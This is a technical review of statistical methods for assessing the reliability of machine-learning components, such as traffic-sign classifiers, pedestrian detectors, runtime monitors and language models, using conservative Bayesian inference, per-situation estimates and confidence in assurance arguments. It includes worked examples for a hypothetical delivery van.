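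The table shows the results of applying their model to the earlier example, with θ at 0.9, ε at 0.00001 and p at 0.0001. The last column gives the worst-case confidence if the assessor has a 1 per cent prior doubt that failures cluster.

| Clean demands | Independence certain | 1% doubt about clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% |
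| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.8% |

Doubt about whether the tests are independent hardly matters at first, but eventually further success lowers confidence. A classifier with a pfd of 0.00001 should fail about five times in 500,000 independent demands. If it never does, the suspicion grows that the tests are not independent. Salako and Zhao prove that any such doubt will eventually undermine the claim if the software can fail at all. Suspecting instead that failures are spread more evenly than chance would allow has a negligible effect.

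Some confidence that the software is perfect prevents the decline, but the worst-case confidence is still limited. With 70 per cent confidence in perfection and 10 per cent doubt about clustering, it cannot exceed 87.5 per cent for a bound of one in 10,000.

A few failures can help build confidence. If λ is 1, a failure cannot follow a success, so one isolated failure rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty as testing continues, though each extra failure makes the test much longer.

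These results qualify the belief, which Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020, that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent. The belief is approximately right for a moderate test and a small doubt, but not for a very long run without failures. The extreme case is also unrealistic for the van, since no patch of fog or low sun lasts forever. An assessor has good grounds for excluding the extreme case if they can show that conditions changed many times during the test, for example because the test frames were drawn in random order from many different days.

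### Two kinds of failure in a binary classifier

Salako and Muhammad apply the method to a classifier with two outputs, the monitor that allows or blocks a driverless car's manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative). They bound the total probability of these two failures.

Logging false positives and false negatives separately can affect the assessor's confidence only once a failure occurs. Suppose the assessor has a lower limit only for the total failure probability, not for each kind of failure. Under the worst-case prior, a good monitor may then produce only false positives. If the first failure is a false negative, the assessor's confidence that the monitor is good drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the assessor can't rule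 out a good monitor and recovers confidence after a finite number of successes.

Setting a separate lower limit for each kind of failure makes recovery after a failure possible but slow. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean classifications. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about ten trillion more clean classifications, a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't. The example uses an extremely strict target, but the van's assessor should also set any lower limit separately for each dangerous kind of error.

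### Popov's criticism and the reply

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) criticises "black-box" methods, including conservative Bayesian inference, that describe a vehicle by a single accident rate. The alternative is a "white-box" model that has a separate accident rate for each operating condition, such as motorway or snow, and treats the operational profile as uncertain.

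Popov's invented example has five conditions and five cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition. But the cars spend 25 per cent of their miles in the most dangerous condition, where the assessor had expected 10 per cent, and the white-box model also updates the profile, which is the estimated share of miles driven in each condition. The overall expected rate, calculated from Popov's figures, therefore rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. It would fall to 1.95 if the profile stayed as the assessor first expected.

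The whole deterioration therefore comes from treating the miles driven as evidence about future use. This is right if the cars were in ordinary service, but wrong if testers deliberately sought out dangerous roads.

Popov then compares the confidence in three bounds after the 500 miles. The "recalculated" column is not in the paper.

| Bound on accidents per mile | Before driving | Conservative inference, printed | Conservative inference, recalculated | Black-box, complete prior | White-box |
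|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| 0.002 | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.454 | 0.560 | 0.361 |
| 0.003 | 0.821 | 0.926 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.763 |

The printed results contain a mistake. In the last row, conservative inference appears more optimistic than a complete prior that fits the same beliefs, which the theorem rules out. This happens because Popov sets ε at 0.001 in every row but raises θ to 0.412 and then to 0.821, which are the prior's confidences for bounds of 0.002 and 0.003. The recalculation uses all three prior confidences correctly, and its results are lower than those of the complete prior, as they should be. In the first row, Popov sets ε equal to p, so the printed confidence does not change.

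The main criticism survives the correction, because the white-box model still gives the lowest confidence in every row.

Popov also objects that conservative inference overreacts to failures. With two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence in a bound of 0.001 falls to about one in 750,000. Low confidence is reasonable, since the observed rate is four times the bound, but the figure is that small mostly because of the lower limit of 0.00001. An assessor who could justify a higher limit, or say more about the prior, would get a higher confidence.

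Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee of conservatism holds only for a given body of evidence and a given statistical model. They argue that if the analysis had included the operating conditions, its result would have been conservative compared with the white-box model. Their classifier example has the same structure, with types of failure in place of conditions. When a log omits the types, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest. For instance, two unlabelled failures could be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

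The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it concedes Popov's practical point. "Conservative" describes the prior, and a conservative prior can't make up for a model that leaves out something important. For the van, the test record should list signs seen in clear, rainy, dark and snowy conditions separately, so a reviewer can see whether the mix of conditions matches the expected profile.

### Filling the template

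In both the Zhao et al. and Bloomfield et al. templates, conservative inference can combine evidence from development with evidence from trials. The formula takes θ and ε from development records and robustness tests, and n and the number of failures from the trials.

The hardest number to defend is θ. It helps to reverse the calculation and ask how small θ could be. The van's classifier made no dangerous error on 5,000 birth frames, and its bound is one in 1,000. With ε at one in 10,000, the worst-case confidence reaches 95 per cent if θ is at least 0.174. The assessor doesn't have to decide between 0.6 and 0.8, but only to argue that the prior confidence is above about 18 per cent. This part of the argument might run:

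- Claim: With at least 95 per cent confidence, the pmi is below one in 1,000.
- Argument (calculation): Combine the prior confidence with the test record by conservative Bayesian inference.
- Side-claim: The frames are independent draws from the van's operational profile, and the testers did not change the classifier.
- Side-claim: The evidence for the prior confidence does not include the 5,000 test frames.
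- Claim: Before the test, an assessor could be at least 18 per cent confident that the pmi was at most one in 10,000.
- Evidence: Development record and robustness-based estimate.
- Claim: The classifier made no dangerous error on the 5,000 frames.
- Evidence: Test record, with the condition and type of any error.

An assessor can't simply use the stated confidence of a robustness-based estimate as θ. If Dong and colleagues' method gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 with 97.5 per cent confidence, that confidence depends on the labels, weights and radius being right, so the assessor should reduce it for doubts about each. Reducing it to 50 per cent would still leave about 98.9 per cent confidence in the van's claim.

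The same prior would not be enough if the test were short or the bound strict. For a bound of one in 10,000, the robustness evidence would have to support an ε well below that. If ε equalled the bound, the 5,000 clean frames would not change the assessor's confidence.

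## Field data and conditions that differ or change

The van's 5,000 clean sign images support a claim about one classifier in Town A, but they provide much weaker support once the van moves to a mountain route, winter arrives or the developers retrain the classifier. To judge how much support remains, an assessor has to know which conditions the images cover, how common those conditions are in the new use and what has changed in the software.

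### A separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each set of conditions. Much of their data would come from vehicles in service, for example from a classifier in "shadow mode", which processes real camera images but does not influence the vehicle.

Engineers choose a few features of the surroundings, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is a situation, so these three features give eight situations. Herd and colleagues assume that the component fails at a roughly constant rate within each situation.

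CUBICS describes what the assessor knows about each situation in Subjective Logic, a form of probability theory that gives doubt its own score. After r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

The three scores add up to 1. The number a is the success rate the assessor would assume without any data, normally 0.5. Uncertainty starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 18 observations.

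A vehicle can't always determine which situation it is in, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible ones. If the vehicle assigns rain a probability of 0.8 and the classifier then fails, the rainy record gains 0.8 of a failure and the dry record gains 0.2. CUBICS calculates a single figure for the whole operating environment by weighting each situation's expected success rate by its probability. It also combines uncertainty about the rates with uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

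In a simulation with 5,000 observations spread over eight situations, the estimates settled close to the true rates, though the distributions for rare situations stayed wider. The true situation was known for each observation, so the simulation did not test the fractional updating.

### A pedestrian detector in fog

Herd and colleagues also applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, an object detector, using 10,000 images from the road-scene collection BDD100K. They counted each person in the images as one trial, which succeeded if the detector found that person. The success rate is therefore the detector's recall, the share of people it finds.

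| Conditions | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure obscures the detector's poor recall in fog, which was measured on only 22 people. If the 22 trials were independent, a detector with the pooled recall would do this badly about once in 18,000 such tests. How poor recall is in fog remains uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.44. Herd and colleagues are therefore too generous in placing fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall looks adequate but needs more testing.

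When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, expected recall was still 0.653, but the uncertainty score was about 21 times the pooled score. By the formula above, about 1,150 observations would give the same uncertainty, although the study had 24,650. The resulting interval is about 4.6 times as wide as the pooled one.

They conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident because it assumes constant conditions. This is a fair warning if the mix of conditions may change. But if the images were independent draws from a fixed operational profile, pooling would give a valid estimate of average recall under that profile, and the narrow interval would be correct. The extra uncertainty would then come from the rules for combining opinions, so an assessor can't treat it as a safety margin for, say, a doubling of foggy days.

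Recall per person is also not a safety-related pmi, because it counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian as much as one directly in front of the car and treats several people in one image as separate trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some misses matter more than others. To estimate a pmi, they would have to count each person once, at a defined moment, and include only dangerous errors.

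### Weak priors and misidentified weather

The assumed rate a hardly matters when data are plentiful. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased expected recall from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. The effect is largest with a single observation. The images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, yet expected recall for such trucks is 0.33 with a at 0.5 and would be 0.6 with a at 0.9.

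Misidentified conditions are a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into the records for foggy dawns and snowy nights to simulate a vehicle misidentifying the weather. Both estimates rose towards the clear-day value, and the foggy-dawn estimate rose sooner because it had little evidence of its own.

With the published counts, moving only 1 per cent of the clear-day evidence, about 42 people, to fog raises expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51. Herd and colleagues report that such mistakes increase uncertainty, so the result does not become overconfident. By their own formula, however, the uncertainty score for fog falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced observations count as genuine evidence.

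Fractional updating can do the same damage even if the vehicle never misidentifies the weather. If it assigns every clear-day image a 99 per cent probability of clear weather and a 1 per cent probability of fog, those 42 observations still end up in the fog record. An assessor should therefore keep doubtful images out of the records for rare situations until someone has checked the weather.

Herd and colleagues list further limits of CUBICS. It never discounts old observations, so a component that has got worse can keep a good score for a long time. It does not account for conditions that nobody listed. The number of situations multiplies with each feature, so ten features with four values each would give more than a million.

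Separate claims for each situation also need much more testing than one average claim. To show its bound of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the van must read 2,995 signs without error in each situation. If one sign in 1,000 appears in fog at dawn, the van would have to pass about three million signs to collect that many. Testers can seek out foggy dawns, or the operator can keep the van off the road in fog.

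### Modelling how often conditions occur

CUBICS calculates the probability of a situation by multiplying the probabilities of its features. This treats the features as independent, which weather rarely is. Suppose 2 per cent of driving is in fog and 10 per cent is at dawn or dusk. Multiplication gives 0.2 per cent for the combination, but if half of the driving in fog is at dawn or dusk, the true share is 1 per cent. Fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's worst situation, would then get one fifth of the weight it should have.

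*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a way to include such links. The engineer starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the operating environment and their properties. For a driverless train, these include track curves, trackside signals and the weather. Each property has a few classes, such as weak or strong wind, and every combination of classes receives a probability.

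There are too many of these probabilities to enter by hand, so the engineer states how common each value is on its own and describes the dependencies as functions, for example that temperatures are higher in summer. Algorithms then compute the joint distribution. Customers and regulators can read and dispute such a model much more easily than a density fitted to compressed images.

Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, as CUBICS assumes it is within a situation. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as is practical.

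Even with a good profile, an average failure rate can be unacceptable. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. The system misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. With equal numbers of both, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires the bound to hold for each group, which means testing each group separately.

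The model also tells testers what to sample, and Wiesbrock gives a formula for how many samples they need:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the required bound and p is the failure rate the developers expect, for example half the bound. The multipliers z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, and both are 1.645 when each risk is 5 per cent. For a bound of one in 1,000, the test needs about 31,500 demands, compared with 2,995 for a clean run. The longer test is fairer to the developer because a classifier that fails once in 2,000 demands would pass it about 95 per cent of the time, but would complete the clean run only 22 per cent of the time.

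### Reusing old results under a new profile

If the mix of conditions changes but the classifier does not, testers can reweight their old results to match the new mix. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and weighting either tester's cat and dog results by that ratio gives 90.7 per cent.

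Reweighting makes the result less precise, so Wiesbrock warns that testers must recalculate its statistical significance. The first tester has only 100 dog images to represent three-sevenths of the demands, so that tester's 1,000 images give an estimate about as precise as 335 images drawn at random in the German ratio would give.

The method also needs enough test cases from every condition that matters, and a clean record can make a shortage easy to miss. Suppose 50 of the van's 5,000 clean frames show snow-covered signs. On the mountain route, where snow covers a fifth of the signs, the reweighted error rate is still zero, because zero errors stay zero under any weights. But 50 clean frames show with 95 per cent confidence only that the misreading rate in snow is below about 5.8 per cent. A rate just below that would add almost 0.012 to the pmi, nearly 12 times the van's bound. The classifier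 in the first section's invented table misread 1 per cent of snowy signs, and a classifier with that error rate would have about a 60 per cent chance of reading all 50 correctly.

### Gaps in field records

Field records can also lack details that the argument needs. Salako and Muhammad model the gap described in the previous section, where a safety monitor's log omits the type of each failure. This omission is harmless until the first failure, but can then make the claim far too optimistic. Their model does not cover wrong labels, unrecorded weather or a shift in the inputs, so the van's assessor can't use it to work out how much a move to the mountain weakens the claim.

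Even a detailed log may not show whether the monitor was right. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later sensor records usually show whether danger followed. If it brakes, the danger may never appear, so a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted.

In Salako and Muhammad's invented log, the monitor intervenes when the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, about three seconds from impact. According to the reconstruction, the car could safely have continued, so the log records the intervention as needless. A different assumption about the other road user could reverse that label. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge this kind of doubt but leave it out of their calculations.

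The van's operator should be equally careful about drawing conclusions from uneventful driving. Many misread signs cause no immediate harm, so a month without an accident doesn't show that the classifier read the signs correctly. The frames become evidence about the pmi only after people have labelled them.

### New versions of the software

Salako and Muhammad's bounds hold only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings. Such changes include retraining the classifier and moving its decision threshold. Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be the safest rule, but much of that evidence would still be relevant.

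They summarise several ways to carry some of it over. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) link conservative forecasts to a staged launch, so that a small fleet gathers evidence before a larger one is deployed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) combine evidence of safe operation before a change with an argument that the change was an improvement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) add some prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps most when the new version has little data of its own. As noted earlier, such confidence is hard to justify for a sign classifier.

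The argument from improvement depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is at least as good. If the assessor has confidence C that the old version met the bound, and confidence φ (phi) that the new one is no worse, then:

confidence that the new version meets the bound ≥ C + φ − 1

With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the van's 5,000 clean frames gave 98.9 per cent confidence in the old classifier. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that retraining did no harm, confidence in the new classifier is at least 97.9 per cent. If the assessor is less than about 96 per cent sure, the formula no longer guarantees the required 95 per cent, and the new classifier needs its own tests.

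Few retrained classifiers deserve that much trust without testing. Training changes many parameters at once, so adding snowy images may reduce errors in snow but introduce new ones in sunshine. Dong and colleagues' ground robot got much worse at stop signs after training meant to make it more robust.

A long list of corrected faults isn't good evidence of improvement either. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

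### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can warn the vehicle when an image looks unlike the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* tests this on a simulated platoon, in which driverless vehicles follow one with a human driver. A classifier reads German traffic signs, and the monitor is SafeML, the colour-comparison tool mentioned earlier. SafeML raises a flag if any of the three colour channels differs from the training images by so much that chance alone would produce such a large difference at most 1 per cent of the time.

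The flag enters a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. The network also takes in the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and sensor quality. It assigns a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

Without the monitor, "fully safe" remained the most likely state for two of three misread signs, with a probability of 42 per cent, the same as for correctly read signs under the same conditions. When the monitor raised a flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, with a probability of 54 per cent if the vehicle was within the speed limit. The vehicle would then fall back on a simpler form of cruise control.

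The 54 per cent reflects how the engineers built the network, not the probability that the classifier misread the sign, because the network gave the same figure for a flagged sign that the classifier had read correctly. The study covers only a few selected images, including two false alarms, and acknowledges that SafeML sometimes misses errors. It shows a sensible reaction to a flag but gives no failure probability for a safety case.

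False alarms could be frequent. If the statistical test works as intended, each colour channel triggers a flag on 1 per cent of familiar images by chance. With three channels, the van would slow down needlessly at between 1 and 3 per cent of familiar signs.

The safety argument needs the rate of dangerous misreadings that nobody catches:

unflagged misreadings per demand = pmi × probability that the monitor misses a misreading

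The earlier table gave a pmi of 0.0021 for the mountain route, about twice the required bound. A monitor that flagged 80 per cent of the misreadings on this route would reduce the rate to about 0.0004. As with the distance guard in the hazard analysis, the formula requires the monitor's performance on the images that the classifier gets wrong, rather than its average performance.

Testers can measure the result directly by treating the classifier and monitor as one component. By the rule for clean runs, the component would meet the bound if they tested it on 2,995 random mountain signs and found no unflagged dangerous misreading. The safety case would still need claims that the van reacts safely to each flag and that it doesn't brake so often that it creates a new danger.

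A monitor can also help check the side-claim that the test images match real use. If SafeML flagged 2 per cent of the test images but flags 10 per cent of signs in service, the inputs have probably changed and the assessor should reopen the case. A steady flag rate is weaker evidence that the images match, since a monitor that compares colours may not detect a new shape of sign.

### Language models and the mix of tasks

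The same user may ask a language model for a contract summary in the morning and a computer program in the afternoon, so its operational profile is a mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, include that mix in a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure:

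success rate p = Σ (share of each task type × success rate on that type)

reliability over n tasks = pⁿ

HIP-LLM groups related task types into domains, such as coding and reasoning. Types in the same domain share a prior distribution, so results on basic programming also inform the estimate for data analysis. The assessor gives a range for each setting of the prior, so the method returns a range of possible answers. The formula for n tasks assumes that they are independent, so each must start in a fresh session. It therefore does not apply to long conversations, or to agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

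Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two coding tests and two reading tests. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions from school exams. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent on the same tests. They then changed the assumed share of school-exam questions. The figures in the table were calculated by applying the two formulas to the raw scores, without accounting for statistical uncertainty.

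| Share of school-exam questions | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, ten tasks in a row | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

Both models stay the same across the rows. The two are almost equally reliable for a user with few school-exam questions, but GPT-4o fails more than two and a half times as often for a user with many. Newer models have since replaced both, but the arithmetic applies to any model with uneven scores.

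The paper's reliability curves put all four models between about 0.80 and 0.87 for the next task, with GPT-4o second. But weighting the paper's own scores by its stated mix gives GPT-4o about 0.68, the lowest of the four. The tests contain too many questions for the priors to explain this gap, so the curves or the scores probably contain an error.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that the three mixes are also assumptions, not measurements of what people ask. Even an accurate mix would leave out how people phrase their requests. The paper cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which changing only the format of a prompt altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile for a language model therefore has to describe how requests vary within each task as well as how often each task occurs.

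The paper applies these ideas to an invented billing assistant. The operator will accept it only if, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice. The estimated failure rate is 1.8 per cent, but the upper bound is 2.9 per cent, so the evidence does not support acceptance. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would produce those figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8 per cent, the operator would need about 1,450 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5 per cent.

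The operator can count those conversations together only while the service, its customers and the scoring stay the same. A new system prompt or document source changes the service, and a new group of customers changes the mix of requests. A stricter reviewer can raise the measured failure rate even if the assistant answers as before. The paper recommends recording a version for each of the three, so the operator can tell which part of the claim needs new evidence.

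## How much confidence the argument itself deserves

Dong and colleagues' robustness-based method can give an upper bound on the pmi with 97.5 per cent confidence, but only if its assumptions hold. The template lists these assumptions as side-claims, and if one is false, the bound may be invalid however high the stated confidence.

### Five side-claims at 95 per cent

Suppose the van's bound depends on five side-claims, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each:

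1. Each cell is small enough to have only one true label.
2. The images represent the roads the van will use.
3. The model gives each cell the correct label.
4. The inputs that testers draw from a cell resemble real ones.
5. Errors in the estimates are independent enough for the variance formula.

If the five side-claims are independent of one another, the assessor can multiply:

0.975 × 0.95⁵ = 0.754

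The argument therefore supports the bound with only about 75 per cent confidence. More robustness tests would hardly help, because removing all statistical uncertainty from the calculation would raise that confidence only to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the assessor would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each side-claim. The bound might still hold if a side-claim were false, for example because the images overstated how common bad weather is, but the argument gives no reason to expect this.

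The side-claims are probably not independent, because one mistake can undermine several. If the developers took all their images on the same few streets in one sunny fortnight, the cell size, the profile and the labels could all be wrong. Shared causes make failures overlap, which raises the chance that all five side-claims are true. In the extreme case, where either all five are true or all five are false, the confidence is 0.975 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. Other doubts exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. For example, a collection can have too much snow or too little, but not both.

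The assessor can avoid assuming that the side-claims are independent by adding all the doubts. The calculation contributes 2.5 per cent and the five side-claims 5 per cent each, for a total of 27.5 per cent. The confidence is then at least 72.5 per cent, however the side-claims depend on one another. This is a Fréchet bound, and it is only three percentage points below the product obtained by assuming independence. It still relies on the individual 95 per cent figures, which are matters of judgement.

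In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they once proposed both. Confidence falls at every level of a tall argument, no matter how its claims are related. With 100 side-claims at 99 per cent each, the product is 37 per cent and the guaranteed floor is zero. Their new method varies with the kind of argument, but it still multiplies by the confidence in each side-claim, so the van's figure would still be about 75 per cent.

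### Recording and answering defeaters

Instead of scoring a doubt, reviewers can write it down and try to resolve it. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false or poorly supported. The 2021 templates of Bloomfield and colleagues use two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a second test in which the van's classifier misread several stop signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For the van's test record, a reviewer might write:

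- Claim: With at least 95 per cent confidence, the pmi is below one in 1,000.
- Undercutting defeater: The 5,000 frames may show the same 50 signs many times.
- Answer: The collection log lists 5,000 different signs.
- Undercutting defeater: The testers deleted blurred frames before the test.
- Answer: None yet. The team must restore the frames and repeat the test.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by building a counter-case, meant to refute the claim. They also held two workshops in 2020 to collect defeaters from other specialists. Outside reviewers are useful because they can raise doubts that nobody on the team has thought of.

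In the "confidence building" pattern, a claim starts with one level of confidence, reviewers assess the defeaters, and a calculation gives a new level. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the pattern in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), with 95 per cent confidence that reliability is better than "three nines", which is the van's bound of one failure in 1,000. They call the calculation a research topic and expect that reviewers will often answer the defeaters until none seems significant, then keep the original confidence. This is practical, but small doubts can accumulate. If five answered defeaters each leave 1 per cent of doubt, 95 per cent confidence could fall to 90 per cent.

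Assurance 2.0, the method that grew out of the manifesto, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start with logical soundness and also consider probability, challenge by reviewers and the risks that remain. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, reviewers mark a claim false if an exact defeater, which directly contradicts the claim, survives investigation, and unsupported if the surviving defeater is exploratory.

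Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers accept a doubt if its risk is below a set threshold, but require them to consider similar doubts together, since ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be. The van's reviewers could treat doubtful image labels in the same way.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Zhao and colleagues report that Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) examined common safety arguments for autonomous systems and their pitfalls. These arguments rely on compliance with standards, a record of safe use, field testing, simulation or formal proof. Zhao and colleagues single out changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for arguments from past use and field tests, including their own. Simulation and proof have gaps too. SMIRK's simulator had few kinds of object, and a proof about tiny pixel changes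 shows little about how a classifier performs in rain.

Zhao and colleagues agree with Koopman, Kane and Black that a credible safety case needs different kinds of evidence, and they present their framework as a supplement to existing arguments. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with separate lines of evidence, and its strength depends on whether those lines can fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the relationship between claims matters. The table applies their formulas to three supporting claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

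| Relationship between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later claims, given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
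| Each supports the whole main claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole main claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of row can therefore matter more than the confidence in any one claim, and someone has to justify it.

In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent confidence that the methods are diverse and independent, which gives about 89.5 per cent. This is too pessimistic, because it is lower than the confidence from testing alone. If the methods overlap completely, testing still gives 95 per cent confidence. Weighting the two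 possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

The two legs of the van's argument might be an operational test that gives 95 per cent confidence in the bound and robustness tests that give 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent again leaves 0.5 per cent. But if both legs use images from the same drives, and there is a 4 per cent chance that those drives were badly unrepresentative, the remaining doubt is about 4.1 per cent, eight times as much. Collecting separate images for the second leg would probably add more confidence than running a larger robustness test on the old ones.

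### Scoring with networks and belief functions

Other researchers calculate a confidence score for the whole argument. Many use Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between claims. Others use belief functions, which score belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, much as CUBICS does for field data.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a Bayesian network for the object detector of a self-parking car. It links three questions about the detector:

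- **Are the data adequate?** The network uses the proportion of samples that show situations relevant to the safety goal.
- **How uncertain is the model?** The developers run the detector repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary.
- **Is the testing adequate?** The developers compare the detector's outputs with the true answers, and assess the test data separately from the training data.

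The network also includes conditions such as rain, lighting and speed, so the car can update the score as it drives. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, which developers can later adjust using simulations or operational data.

The data measure is crude because a thousand nearly identical photographs of one rainy car park raise it as much as a thousand different rainy scenes. The final score also needs calibration. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance of meeting a required bound only once someone has shown that about nine in ten detectors with that score meet theirs. An assessor could use such a network to help choose the unexplained θ in the 2020 framework, but much of the judgement would then move into the experts' probability tables.

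Bloomfield and Rushby use a small network to examine software testing. With probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air", a correct program passes the tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33 per cent of the time. Passing raises confidence in the program only from 98.5 to 99.5 per cent, so most of the confidence was there before the test. The main weakness is the oracle that judges the answers. Testing only programs whose specifications look easy to test cuts the pass rate for incorrect programs to 13 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby value the network more for revealing weak points than for its final figure. For the van, such a network would direct attention to the people who check the labels.

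### The case against confidence scores

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 scoring techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway adapted the inventors' examples and obtained implausible results from nine techniques. They had no suitable example to adapt for the other three.

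One belief-function technique scored an argument that a system had dealt with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence to the contrary, belief in the main claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and belief dropped to 0.079. In a technique based on a Bayesian network, when they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

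Graydon and Holloway argue that inventors of a technique must show that its scores are trustworthy, and that a plausible worked example cannot do this. They also warn that a number's precision can lead people to trust it more than they should. They do not conclude that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

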